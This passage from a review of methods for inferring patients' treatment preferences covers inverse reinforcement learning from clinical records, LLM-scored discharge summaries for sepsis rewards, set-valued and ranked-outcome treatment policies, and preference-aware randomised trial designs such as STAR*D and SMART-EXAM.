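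Bad prescribing is only one possible reason for a low success rate. Clinicians may have been pursuing goals that neither outcome includes, such as better sleep or a lower risk of suicide. They may also have prescribed antidepressants to patients who were getting worse in ways that the records don't show. The drugs would then look harmful for the patients who received them, and prescribing them would look like a mistake.

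A simple precaution would be to search only among weights that agree with clinicians' choices more than half the time, and to report the agreement rate for every weight on the grid. If no weight passes, the model fits badly and the analyst should not use it to recommend treatments.

### Separating goals from mistakes

The coin-toss problem is a small case of a general one. A doctor who pursues a goal perfectly makes the same choices as a doctor who pursues the opposite goal and always gets it wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle such cases, because some absurd combinations of goals and mistakes are about as simple as the reasonable one. An observer therefore has to make assumptions about how people go wrong.

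Even an observer who knows exactly how people make mistakes can't recover a unique reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out this ambiguity in 2000, in one of the founding papers of inverse reinforcement learning. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe its exact form for people who follow Boltzmann rationality. If *r* is the true reward for treatment *a* in state *s*, then for any function *c* of the state, the reward

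r(a, s) + c(s) − γ × (expected value of c in the next state)

leads to exactly the same behaviour. Here γ is the factor by which the person discounts each later period. Over a course of treatment the added terms cancel, except for *c* in the initial state, which no treatment can change.

Choices therefore show how much better one treatment is than another in a given state, counting their later effects, but not how good it is to be in that state. Treatment records might show that doctors prefer lithium to a placebo for a manic patient without showing how bad mania is. A health utility is supposed to measure how good or bad a state is, so treatment records can't replace the standard gamble or the time trade-off for estimating health utilities.

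The usual remedy is to fix part of the reward by convention, for instance by giving "no treatment" an immediate reward of zero in every state. This singles out one reward function, but the data don't support the convention. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that an analyst who only wants to compare two treatment policies doesn't need it, because the difference in value between them is the same for every reward function that fits the behaviour. This holds as long as the discount factor is known and the way patients' states change stays the same. The result still assumes Boltzmann rationality, so it doesn't protect against systematic mistakes.

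Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, add the assumption that a clinician who departs far from the consensus is probably wrong. They infer a reward from intensive care records, remove the courses of treatment that deviate most from what other clinicians do, and infer the reward again from the rest. The benefit of this pruning varied by disease and demographic group. Pruning can remove individual lapses but not errors that a whole profession shares. It may also discard the records of patients who wanted and received unusual treatment.

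Some researchers avoid inferring goals altogether. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025), Matsson and colleagues use decision trees to group patients whom doctors treat similarly, then recommend the most common treatment in each group. A variant picks whichever of the few most common treatments had the best average outcome. Using data on rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, they estimated that such policies would on average do better than current practice. Their estimates for reinforcement learning policies varied too much to be very useful, partly because those policies often chose treatments that doctors rarely gave.

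This is a sensible way to reduce arbitrary differences between doctors. Matsson and colleagues point out that if the records contain everything that affects both treatment and outcome, the remaining variation within a group reflects differences in practice. But it may also reflect what patients want. Suppose 70% of a group get an injected drug and 30% get tablets because they hate needles. A policy that gives everyone the most common treatment will give injections to that 30% too.

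### What the doctor saw and the records omit

Doctors often act on information that is never recorded in a database, such as how a patient looks or what the family says. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for everyone else. Doctors measure blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset leaves it out. An analyst sees apparently identical patients, of whom 75% get B and 25% get A.

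An analyst using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would conclude that B is better and that doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. The two-option formula for Boltzmann rationality gives an inferred advantage for B of ln 3, or about 1.1, for every patient. In fact, no doctor made a mistake, and a quarter of the patients would be worse off with B. The records fit both explanations, so the choice between them depends on whether the analyst trusts the data or the doctors more.

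The missing fact could just as well be a preference. If the patients had a strong dread of mania instead of low blood pressure, the records would look the same. An analyst who treated the minority choice as error would then discard the evidence about preferences that the method was meant to find.

Benac and colleagues trust the doctors and ask how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' decisions to look nearly optimal. Their method first fits one reward function to all the records. It then holds that function fixed and fits an adjustment to it for each patient, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments small. The average size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing.

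They tested this by hiding information on purpose. In a cancer simulator with 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy, the average adjustment grew from 0.54 to 0.91 to 1.65 as they hid more of the patient's condition. Records of low blood pressure in intensive care gave a similar result. There the decision each hour was whether to give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither:

| Information available to the model | Decisions matched by the shared reward | Decisions matched after adjustment | Average adjustment |
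|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

Adding measurements that hardly predict treatment barely changed the adjustment, while adding useful ones cut it by more than half. The measure therefore seems to respond to information that matters for the decision rather than to the number of variables.

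The rise to about 90% is much weaker evidence that doctors were acting well on hidden information. Each patient's adjustment has up to 120 numbers (30 locations in the data for each of four actions), and the method fits them to the same decisions it then matches. A careless doctor's choices would produce adjustments too. Benac and colleagues say their measure applies only if the decision-makers were near-optimal experts, and that it can't recover the missing information. An analyst can use the measure to detect that a third or more of the decisions don't follow from the shared reward, but not to tell whether the cause is hidden facts, patients' wishes or mistakes.

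### Learning goals from discharge summaries

Doctors' notes contain some of what the measurements leave out. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used these notes to learn a reward function for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The decisions, made every four hours for up to 72 hours, were how much intravenous fluid to give and what dose of drugs to raise blood pressure.

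They started with 25,370 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. A language model read each discharge summary, the account that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital or dies, and scored the course of treatment from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 were for patients who died, 3 for survivors with a very poor outcome, and 4 and 5 for partial and good recoveries. The model also rated how much each summary revealed about the treatment of sepsis.

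Tan and colleagues then paired patients with different scores and trained a reward function to give the higher-scoring patient the higher total reward. They used the same formula as for choices between two options, and weighted pairs more heavily when the scores differed more and the summaries were more informative. The reward function takes only measurements and treatments as input, so a hospital could use the resulting policy without giving it any notes.

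Three clinicians checked 150 of the summaries. The language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.910 and 0.917 on a weighted kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement). The learned reward also tracked several outcomes better than a reward based only on survival did:

| Rank correlation with | Reward from summaries | Reward from survival only |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | −0.57 | −0.64 |
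| Days alive without organ support, out of 7 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Quality of discharge (a proxy for recovery) | 0.59 | 0.41 |

When Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients before training, these correlations nearly vanished. The summaries therefore added information about recovery that survival alone misses, though they made the reward track death slightly less closely.

Whether the resulting policy would help patients is much less certain. No doctor followed it, so Tan and colleagues measured how far doctors' doses had differed from the policy's and compared that with how patients fared. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement was associated with 0.84 fewer days without organ support and about 1.6 times the odds of death. The association with death was about as strong for a policy trained only on survival, but the association with organ support was stronger for this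 policy than for any of the alternatives, including those trained on rewards written by hand. The policies ranked the same in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, although the associations were weaker.

Tan and colleagues stress that these are associations, not effects. Patients who deteriorate tend to get more drugs and also tend to do badly, so moderate doses will seem to have been the right recommendation for them. The analysis adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but not for everything that happened afterwards. It is somewhat reassuring that a policy that chose doses at random showed no consistent association, but a policy that always recommended minimal treatment would have been a harder test.

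### Whose preferences do the records reveal?

The sepsis scores contain a value judgement that many patients would reject. The language model's instructions strongly favour a score of 3, "poor outcome", when a patient moves to hospice or comfort care. A patient who asked for and received comfort care therefore scores lower than one who survives with serious lasting illness. Every death also scores below every survival, including survival with a catastrophic and irreversible brain injury. Yet at least half of the older people in the Newcastle gamble study considered a severe stroke no better than death.

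The clinicians' agreement with the model doesn't settle this. They scored the summaries by the same rules, so their agreement shows that the model applied the rules as clinicians would. The values come from the researchers who wrote the rules and the doctors who wrote the summaries, and nobody asked the patients about their own values.

Treatment choices have a similar problem. Luckett and colleagues' weight describes patients only if doctors know what their patients want and act on it. In the Avon study of atrial fibrillation, prescriptions matched patients' own utilities hardly more often than chance. If that is typical, the success rate is close to one half even when researchers have measured the utilities directly, and estimates of the weight from prescriptions will be imprecise at best.

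The estimate could also be precise but reflect the physician's preferences instead of the patient's. In the study by Devereaux and colleagues, physicians treated a stroke as equal to 1.5 severe bleeds, while patients treated it as equal to 2.5. If physicians prescribe by their own trade-off, a method that learns from prescriptions will estimate the patients' value as 1.5.

Hospitals and insurers also influence treatment choices. A doctor may avoid a drug because the hospital doesn't stock it, or because the patient can't afford it. In the published STEP-BD analysis of depression and mania, insured patients seemed to put more weight on depression. The estimate is very uncertain (a coefficient of 4.3 with a standard error of 3.2), and even if the difference is real, it may reflect which treatments insured patients can get rather than what they want.

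Researchers could partly separate these influences by comparing similar patients across doctors and hospitals. An inferred weight that changes when a patient moves to another doctor probably reflects the doctor, while one that changes for every doctor in a hospital when the list of approved drugs changes reflects the hospital. A more direct test would be to ask a sample of patients about their preferences before treatment and check whether the weights inferred from their doctors' choices predict the answers. Luckett and colleagues' weights depend only on recorded characteristics, so at best they could predict differences between groups of patients, and doctors would still have to ask each patient.

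## Choosing a treatment when the patient's preference is uncertain

Questionnaires and treatment records usually leave a range of plausible preference weights for each patient, and the doctor still has to choose a treatment. Some methods average over that range or guard against the worst case within it. Others avoid settling on a weight by offering several treatments, showing which weights would favour each one, or ranking the outcomes instead of weighing them.

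### Three policies from the same questionnaire

Zitovsky and colleagues define three policies for LUQ-Learning. All three start from the probabilities that the questionnaire model gives to a patient's possible weights:

- The mean policy picks the treatment with the highest utility at the patient's average weight.
- The modal policy picks the treatment that is most likely to be the best one for the patient. A computer draws many possible weights, finds the best treatment for each, and counts which treatment comes up most often.
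- The robust policy finds each treatment's lowest utility within a region of plausible weights, then picks the treatment whose lowest utility is highest.

These policies can disagree. In the earlier A/B example, A is better when the weight on benefit is above 0.6. Suppose a patient's weight is 0.50 with probability 0.6 and 0.95 with probability 0.4:

| | u if w = 0.50 | u if w = 0.95 | Average u | Lowest u |
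|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.600 | 0.780 | 0.672 | 0.600 |
| Treatment B | 0.650 | 0.605 | 0.632 | 0.605 |

The mean policy picks A, while the modal policy picks B because B is better with probability 0.6. If the region contains just these two weights, the robust policy also picks B, but only by 0.005.

The modal policy picks the better treatment more often here, but it doesn't account for the size of the loss when it is wrong. A patient who gets A when B would be better loses 0.05, while one who gets B when A would be better loses 0.175. The average loss is therefore 0.03 with A and 0.07 with B.

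The robust policy limits how low the utility can be, but it doesn't minimize the loss from a wrong choice. A doctor who wanted to keep that loss small would pick A, which risks a loss of 0.05, compared with 0.175 for B. The robust choice also depends on where the researcher puts the zero on each scale. If both benefit scores were 0.1 lower, A's lowest utility would be 0.55 and B's would be 0.51, so the robust policy would switch to A. But the difference between the treatments would stay the same at every weight, and the other two policies would not change.

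Someone also has to decide how cautious the robust policy should be. In the published version, they do this by choosing how many standard deviations the region extends on either side of the average weight. In this example, the policy picks A if that number is below about 0.6 and B if it is above.

Zitovsky and colleagues recommend the mean policy when the preference model fits well and little uncertainty remains. They prefer the modal policy when uncertainty is large and the aim is to suit as many patients as possible, and the robust policy when a bad match could have serious consequences. Their main simulations tested only the mean policy.

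### What the guarantees cover

Zitovsky and colleagues also derive limits on how much average utility the modal and robust policies can lose compared with the mean policy. If a patient's weight is known exactly from the questionnaire, the three policies coincide, so there is no loss. The limits become looser as uncertainty about the weight grows, and they add up over successive decisions. The limit for the modal policy also depends on how likely its treatment is to be the best one. In the example, this limit is 0.09 and the actual loss is 0.04. A clinic could set a maximum acceptable loss in advance and check whether a policy stays within it.

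The sharper of the two limits on the robust policy's loss is wrong as published. With a region of one standard deviation, the robust policy chooses B and loses 0.04, but the formula allows a loss of only 0.022. The formula uses the spread of possible utilities under the robust policy's treatment, but the argument works if it uses the spread under the mean policy's treatment instead, which gives a limit of 0.088. The looser limit, which Zitovsky and colleagues use to set the size of the region, doesn't have this problem.

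Even a correct limit applies only to the average loss. A patient whose weight is 0.95 loses 0.175 under the modal policy, almost twice the limit.

The limits also assume that the preference model is right. Zitovsky and colleagues warn that if the model gives the wrong probabilities, the robust policy's region may not contain the patient's true weight. They advise researchers to compare several models on answers not used to fit them, and to check whether the chosen model reproduces the pattern of real answers. These checks can catch a model that predicts answers badly, but not the scaling mistake described earlier, in which the formula spreads the weights from 0 to 1 although they all lie between 0.7 and 0.9. For a patient with a middling score, the robust policy's region might then run from 0.4 to 0.6 when the true weight is 0.8.

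### Recommending a set of treatments

*Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2012) describes a policy for choosing treatments without a preference weight. For each outcome, the policy requires only the smallest difference that would make a clinician change treatment if everything else stayed the same. When there are two treatments, it recommends only one if that treatment is better by at least that much on one outcome and not worse by that much on the other. Otherwise it returns both and leaves the choice to the patient and clinician.

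If the smallest meaningful difference is 0.1 on both scales, the policy returns both A and B. If clinicians instead consider 0.25 the smallest meaningful difference in benefit, A's advantage of 0.2 doesn't count, and the policy recommends only B. A patient with a weight of 0.95 would never be offered A and would lose 0.175. Clinicians can set these thresholds without comparing benefit with tolerability, but the thresholds still determine which trade-offs patients can make.

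The policy also returns both treatments when they hardly differ. The doctor needs to know when this is the case, because a patient can choose between nearly equal drugs by price or convenience, but has to think about what matters more if each drug is better on a different outcome. The method estimates the average outcomes under each treatment, so the doctor can show these alongside the list.

Laber and colleagues tried the method on data from a trial for chronic depression that compared the drug nefazodone alone with the drug plus cognitive behavioural therapy. They used depression and physical functioning as the outcomes and had complete data for 336 patients. The policy recommended the drug alone for only five of them. For the rest, it recommended the combination or, mainly where the predicted differences were small, returned both options. The therapy required up to two clinic visits a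 week, a burden that neither outcome measured but that patients given both options could still consider.

Sets complicate Q-learning's backward calculation because nobody knows yet which treatment the patient will take if the second-stage rule returns two. Laber and colleagues therefore consider many second-stage rules that a clinician could follow while staying within the sets. They keep a first treatment if it is acceptable under at least one of these rules. This allows for preferences that change during treatment, but it can also keep a first treatment because of a later choice that hardly anyone would make.

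### The best treatment for every weight

Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, keep the preference weight but don't ask the patient for it. They compute the best policy for every possible weight, then report the range of weights over which each treatment is best. *Inverse Preference Elicitation* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2011), a talk about the method, uses an example with four treatments. Here *w* is the weight on the first outcome:

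| First outcome | Second outcome | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | w is above 0.57 |
| 5 | 6 | w is between 0.25 and 0.57 |
| 2 | 7 | w is below 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | Never |

At the last stage, each treatment's predicted utility is a straight line plotted against the weight *w*. The best treatment at each weight is the one with the highest line, and it changes at the thresholds where the top lines cross. For the previous stage, the best future value is a line with bends at those thresholds, so the computer has to handle each straight piece separately. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of stages, although the policy may still be simple.

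Lizotte and colleagues applied the method to CATIE, the schizophrenia trial that Butler and colleagues also used. They measured symptoms and body mass index, because several antipsychotics cause weight gain. For patients starting the trial, olanzapine was best if only symptoms mattered and ziprasidone was best if only body weight did. Perphenazine and quetiapine were never best, whatever the patient's preference or initial symptoms. Among patients whose first drug had failed to control their symptoms, clozapine was best unless they cared strongly about body weight.

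The talk turned an earlier analysis into a simple decision aid. These are its recommendations for the first drug:

| Patient's preference | Lower or moderate symptoms | Higher symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly favours symptom relief | Olanzapine | Olanzapine |
| Mildly favours symptom relief | Olanzapine or ziprasidone | Olanzapine |
| Mildly favours weight control | Ziprasidone | Olanzapine or ziprasidone |
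| Strongly favours weight control | Ziprasidone | Ziprasidone |

For three of the four answers, a rough preference is enough to choose a drug. A precise weight would help only with the remaining answer, and which answer that is depends on the patient's symptoms.

These recommendations are less certain than they look. The 2012 analysis didn't correct for bias from missing data or estimate the uncertainty in its thresholds. The list of drugs worth considering also depends on which outcomes the researchers measure. When they added quality of life as a third outcome, the list grew to include all five starting drugs, each for at least some patients. Because the method assumes a weighted average of outcomes, it would never recommend the compromise treatment in the earlier three-treatment example.

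### Ranking outcomes instead of weighing them

Some experts can say which outcome matters most but not by how much. Duke, Laber and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes*, propose a policy for this case. It needs a ranking and, for each outcome, a difference small enough to ignore:

1. Find all the policies that come close enough to the best achievable result on the top outcome.
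2. Among these, keep those that also come close enough to the best achievable result on the next outcome. Continue down the ranking for as long as at least one policy remains.
3. If some policies are close enough on every outcome, choose the one that does best on the top outcome. Otherwise, take the policies that remained before the first outcome on which none was close enough, and choose the one that does best on that outcome.

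Duke and colleagues prove that any policy doing meaningfully better on one of the outcomes considered must fall meaningfully short of the best result on a more important one.

The choice of treatment can depend on how large a difference the clinic ignores. Suppose benefit ranks first in the A/B example. If the clinic ignores differences in benefit of up to 0.1, only A remains after the first step. If it ignores differences of up to 0.25, B also remains and is chosen because it is more tolerable. A ranking also contains less information than a weight. For example, a patient who gives benefit a weight of 0.55 ranks it first but is still better off with B.

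Duke and colleagues developed the method for a SMART of online HIV prevention programmes for adolescent men who have sex with men. The top outcome was avoiding condomless anal sex with casual partners, followed by getting tested and then by confidence in using condoms. They used data from 1,024 participants and ignored differences of up to 0.05 on each outcome. They built the policies on half of the data and evaluated them on the other half:

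| Policy | Avoided condomless sex with casual partners | Got tested | Confidence, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked outcomes | 91% | 9% | 0.79 |
| Best for avoiding condomless sex | 91% | 4% | 0.73 |
| Best for testing | 78% | 13% | 0.73 |
| Best for confidence | 80% | 8% | 0.80 |
| The trial's four fixed sequences | 79–83% | 5–10% | 0.72–0.74 |

The ranked policy did as well on the top outcome as the policy that pursued only that outcome, and about twice as many participants got tested. This is a good result, but the threshold for testing is generous. The method treats a fall from 13% to 9% as no difference, even though that is a loss of nearly a third of the best achievable rate.

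The researchers, who had no good questionnaire for measuring participants' preferences, ranked the outcomes themselves. Such a ranking suits a public health programme with an agreed main goal better than a choice between symptom relief and side effects, where patients would rank the outcomes differently. When outcomes conflict, it can also lead to poor results on the lower-ranked ones. In one simulation, the ranked policy scored 2.93, −1.12 and −2.93 on the three outcomes, while a policy that maximised their plain average scored −2.16, 3.08 and 2.15.

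### When to ask another question

A question about preferences can improve treatment only if some answer to it would change the choice. In the example with weights of 0.50 and 0.95, a doctor who follows the mean policy gives A and loses 0.03 on average, so no question can improve the average result by more than that. If the possible weights were 0.65 and 0.95, both would favour A, so even a question that revealed the exact weight would not improve treatment.

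Real answers are less reliable, so a question is usually worth less than the maximum. Two invented yes-or-no questions show how much this matters:

| | Says yes if w = 0.50 | Says yes if w = 0.95 | Treatment after yes | Treatment after no | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 30% | 90% | A | B | 0.014 |
| Question 2 | 50% | 70% | A | A | 0 |

The doctor learns something about the patient from the second question, but even after a no, the average weight is 0.63, so the doctor still gives A. Two separate questions of this quality could change the treatment if the patient said no to both, though the average gain would be only about 0.001.

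Zitovsky and colleagues suggest that researchers collect preference data in a way that reduces the remaining uncertainty about the weights. It would be better to choose the questions that most improve the expected result of treatment, because a question can reduce uncertainty without helping anyone, as the second question does. In adaptive treatment, the expected result should include the effect on later decisions, since an answer that makes no difference today may matter when the next pair of drugs has a different threshold. With LUQ-Learning, researchers can also skip the questionnaire at some stages, but the weights will be less precise.

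Sometimes the doctor can ask about the threshold directly. The poster *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy) suggests telling patients how many points of symptom relief they would need to be willing to give up for a point of better functioning before a particular treatment made sense. In the A/B example, A suits a patient who would give up more than 1.5 points of tolerability for one point of benefit, so the doctor only has to find out whether the patient would give up more than that. Few patients think in points, so the doctor would have to describe the symptoms and side effects, much as in a probability trade-off.

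Better evidence about the drugs may help more than asking the patient another question. If A's benefit score turned out to be 0.7, as in the earlier variation, the mean policy would switch to B even with no new information about the patient.

### Does a set hand the difficulty back to people?

A critic could object that a policy that returns two treatments leaves the hard part of the decision to the patient. Patients want advice because they find the choice difficult, and a list doesn't make it easier.

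A list can help more than the objection implies, because it excludes poor treatments. Laber and colleagues simulated a setting in which 80% of patients had one clearly better treatment. In that setting, a clinician who always picked the worst treatment on the list did better than one who chose from all the treatments and was right 75% of the time. In other simulations, where the treatments conflicted for 45% or 80% of patients, a fixed weight that was only slightly wrong could do nearly as badly as always picking the worst treatment on the list. A clinician who picked the better treatment from the list 75% of the time got fairly stable results across different patient preferences.

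The case for offering both treatments depends heavily on the assumed 75%. In the A/B example, the mean policy loses 0.03 on average. If the doctor offers both treatments and the patient gets the right one with probability *p*, whatever their weight, the average loss is 0.10 × (1 − *p*). Offering both is better only if *p* is above 0.70. In the Avon study of atrial fibrillation, prescriptions matched the analysis based on patients' own utilities only 54% of the time. Patients who see the predicted outcomes and take part in the choice may do much better, especially if their preferences are strong, but the simulations don't test this.

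The objection is more serious when the patient can't take part. In *Set-Valued Dynamic Treatment Regimes for Competing Outcomes* (Laber and Lizotte, 2013), the method narrows the options and a decision maker chooses among them. The paper suggests using it when patients are unwilling or unable to say what they want, but then someone else has to choose, and relatives guess patients' wishes correctly only about 68% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from guessing patients' answers to imagined scenarios rather than choosing between A and B. Still, it gives little reason to expect a surrogate who has only the list of options to do better than the mean policy.

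If the patient can take part, a doctor could combine the two approaches by offering the treatments in the set and explaining which preferences favour each one. The patient would still have to make the value judgement, but would know what it depends on. A single recommendation also relies on a value judgement, in the form of a weight that the patient may never have seen.

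## Randomised trials of treatment sequences in which preferences play a part

The most direct test of a preference-guided policy would randomise patients between that policy and one that ignores their preferences. Like a trial of measured utilities, it would probably need thousands of patients. Most trials aim only to find out what each treatment or sequence does, and patients' preferences make even that difficult. Someone who strongly wants one treatment may refuse to be randomised, especially if their own doctor could prescribe it anyway. Others agree, get the treatment they didn't want, and then skip sessions or drop out. Patients may also do better because they got the treatment they wanted.

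In these trials, "preference" usually means wanting a particular treatment, which differs from a preference weight. A patient may want exercise because side effects matter a lot to them, but they may also want it because they think tablets don't work or because the gym is nearby.

### Treatment, selection and preference effects

Take two invented treatments for back pain, exercise and tablets. Half the patients would choose each one. The table shows the average improvement in points, depending on what patients want and what they get:

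| | Gets exercise | Gets tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Wants exercise | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Wants tablets | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Three different effects are at work in these figures:

- The treatment effect is the difference between the columns. Exercise averages 3.2 and tablets 2.8, so the effect is 0.4.
- The selection effect is the difference between the rows. Patients who want exercise average 3.5 and those who want tablets average 2.5, a difference of 1.0 whatever they get. They may be younger or less ill.
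- The preference effect is the difference between getting the wanted treatment and getting the other one. The averages are 3.3 and 2.7, so the effect is 0.6.

If researchers let everyone choose, they see 4.0 for exercise and 2.6 for tablets. The gap of 1.4 is the treatment effect plus the selection effect, and is more than three times the treatment effect alone.

Rücker's 1989 design can separate the three. It first randomises patients to a choice group or a random group. In the choice group, half the patients choose exercise, and they average 4.0. In the random group, patients given exercise average 3.2. Half of them must have wanted exercise too, so the other half average 2.4, because (4.0 + 2.4)/2 = 3.2. The same calculation for tablets gives 3.0. Researchers can fill in the whole table this way without asking anyone in the random group what they wanted. But they have to assume that choosing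 itself has no effect, so that patients who choose exercise do as well as those who want it and get it by chance.

*SMART-EXAM* (Wang, Deliu and colleagues, 2023) describes two alternatives. In a fully randomised preference trial, patients say which treatment they want, and then all of them are randomised. This design fills in the table directly, but stated preferences may not match what people would choose, and it may be unethical to ask and then ignore the answer. In a partially randomised trial, patients with strong preferences get the treatment they want and the rest are randomised. This design can recruit people who would refuse an ordinary trial, but the randomised comparison then covers only patients without strong preferences.

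Even a complete table does not show what causes the preference effect. Patients may do better with the treatment they want because they try harder, or because they have correctly judged what suits them.

### Does getting the preferred treatment help?

*Patients' preferences within randomised trials* (Preference Collaborative Review Group, 2008) combined patient-level data from eight trials of treatments for back pain and similar conditions, all of which had asked about preferences before randomising. Patients who got the treatment they wanted did better than patients with no preference by 0.16 standard deviations, though the data were consistent with almost no difference. Patients with a preference may also differ in other ways from patients without one. Comparing patients who got the treatment they wanted with those who wanted a different one is less affected by this problem, and gave a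 similar difference of 0.15 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. On a ten-point pain scale with a standard deviation of 2, that is 0.3 points.

The evidence on dropping out is stronger. *Association of Patient Treatment Preference With Dropout and Clinical Outcomes in Adult Psychosocial Mental Health Interventions* (Windle, Tee and colleagues, 2020) combined 29 trials with 5,294 participants. People who got the psychological treatment they preferred were 38% less likely to drop out, but their symptoms did not improve significantly more. Giving patients the treatment they prefer therefore seems to keep more of them in treatment without making much difference to their health on average.

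### What depressed patients would accept in STAR*D

STAR*D was an early and very large SMART for depression. All 4,041 patients started on the antidepressant citalopram, and 1,439 went on to a second step with seven options. Four options replaced citalopram with one of three other antidepressants or with cognitive therapy, a talking treatment. The other three kept citalopram and added one of two drugs or cognitive therapy.

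Patients and their clinicians could rule out whole strategies before the trial randomised the patients among the remaining options. Patients could refuse to switch treatments, add another or have cognitive therapy, but they could not pick a particular drug. Anyone who would accept only one option had to leave the study.

*Acceptability of Second-Step Treatments to Depressed Outpatients* reports what they accepted:

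| Accepted | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Switching only | 687 | 48% |
| Adding only | 586 | 41% |
| Both switching and adding | 166 | 12% |
| Cognitive therapy, in either form | 369 | 26% |
| All seven options | 21 | 1% |

(The last two rows overlap with the first three.) If the trial had required patients to accept every option, it could have randomised 21 people.

Allowing refusals kept patients who refused a strategy in the study but weakened some of its comparisons. Only the 166 patients who accepted both strategies could provide a randomised comparison of switching with adding. That is about 80 per group, whereas researchers would need about 360 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between remission rates of 21% and 30%.

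STAR*D found roughly those rates, 18% to 25% for the three drug switches and 30% for both added drugs. The difference may be a selection effect, so it doesn't show that adding a drug works better. Patients whose symptoms had improved more on citalopram were less likely to accept a switch. Each extra 5% of improvement multiplied the odds of accepting a switch by 0.90, so a patient who had improved by 40% had about half the odds of one who had improved by 10%. The patients who added a drug had therefore tended to improve more on citalopram than those who switched.

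The comparisons between cognitive therapy and drugs also had fewer patients than the roughly 200 per arm that the researchers had planned. Among patients willing to add either treatment, 65 got cognitive therapy and 117 got a drug. Among those willing to switch to either, 36 got cognitive therapy and 86 got a drug. The trial could therefore reliably detect only differences in remission rates of at least 22.5 percentage points in the first comparison and 29 in the second, instead of the planned 15.

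Acceptance also changed with experience. The odds of accepting a switch were almost nine times as high for patients with severe side effects from citalopram as for patients with none. Researchers who asked about preferences only at the start of a trial would have missed this.

These refusals reflect more than patients' values. STAR*D recorded only what the patient and clinician agreed on, so a refusal may have been the clinician's idea. Some patients may have turned down cognitive therapy because the therapist worked elsewhere or because their insurance required a payment. Everyone in the study had also agreed to start with a drug, which probably discouraged people who preferred talking treatments from joining.

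### Letting some patients choose at each stage

Wank and colleagues extend the partially randomised trial to treatment sequences in *A Partially Randomized Patient Preference, Sequential, Multiple-Assignment, Randomized Trial Design* (2024). At each of two stages, patients who prefer a particular treatment get it, and the trial randomises those with no preference. So a patient can choose the first treatment and be randomised to the second, or the other way round. Each stage ends with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the patient has responded.

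The aim is to compare the policies built into the trial, such as "start with P, and add X if it fails". Wank and colleagues use weighted and replicated regression, a standard method for SMARTs. Suppose a trial with two options at each stage randomises everyone at the start and re-randomises only those who don't respond. A responder had a one-in-two chance of getting their treatment, so they get a weight of 2. A non-responder had a one-in-four chance of getting their sequence, so they get a weight of 4. Without the weights, the results would overrepresent responders. The analysis also copies each responder's data, because someone who responds to P has followed both "add X if P fails" and "add Y if P fails" and should count towards both.

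Wank and colleagues analyse patients who chose their treatment together with randomised patients. In their simulations, this gave estimates that had negligible bias and were more precise than those from the randomised patients alone.

A real trial could have more bias, because weights based on chance can't make people who chose comparable with people who didn't. Suppose half the patients in the back-pain example have no preference, and average 3.2 with exercise and 2.8 with tablets. The other half choose, and average 4.0 and 2.6. If an analyst pools everyone, exercise averages 3.6 and tablets 2.7, a gap of 0.9 instead of 0.4. Adding a regression term that lets all choosers do better by the same amount leaves the gap at 0.9, because the patients who choose exercise differ from those who choose tablets.

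The analyst can remove this bias by estimating a separate gap for choosers, but then the choosers no longer help estimate the gap of 0.4. The extra precision therefore depends on an assumption about how alike the two groups are. A sensible check is to report the estimate from randomised patients next to the pooled one. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the pooled one is suspect.

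### Shifting the odds towards what patients want

Wang and colleagues' design, SMART-EXAM, randomises everyone but changes the odds after the first stage, in which each treatment is equally likely. Patients who don't respond to their first treatment then say which of two second treatments they want, and researchers use earlier data to predict how much each patient would gain from the more popular one. The trial has a fixed number of places for each treatment.

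An imaginary market sets the odds. Every patient gets the same budget, 1 unit, to spend on chances of the popular treatment. Its price for a given patient is

price = β + η × predicted gain

where the gain is standardised to average 0 across patients. The number η is between −1 and 0, so patients who should gain more pay less. Patients who want the popular treatment buy as large a chance of it as they can afford, up to certainty, and patients who want the other treatment buy none. A computer adjusts β until the expected number of patients fits the places.

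Suppose there are 100 non-responders and 50 places for each of treatments A and B. Seventy patients want A, and half of them should gain one standard deviation more than average from it, the other half one less. If η is −0.5, the market balances at β = 1.56. The prices are then 1.06 and 2.06, which buy chances of 94% and 49%. Patients who want B have no chance of getting A, which would make it impossible to learn how A works for them. The design therefore pulls all the chances towards 50% until they lie between a floor and a ceiling, here 20% and 80%:

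| Patients | Number | Chance of A | Chance of the treatment they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want A and should gain more from it | 35 | 77% | 77% |
| Want A and should gain less from it | 35 | 49% | 49% |
| Want B | 30 | 20% | 80% |

On average, patients now have a 68% chance of getting what they want, compared with 50% in an ordinary SMART. The expected number who get A is still 50.

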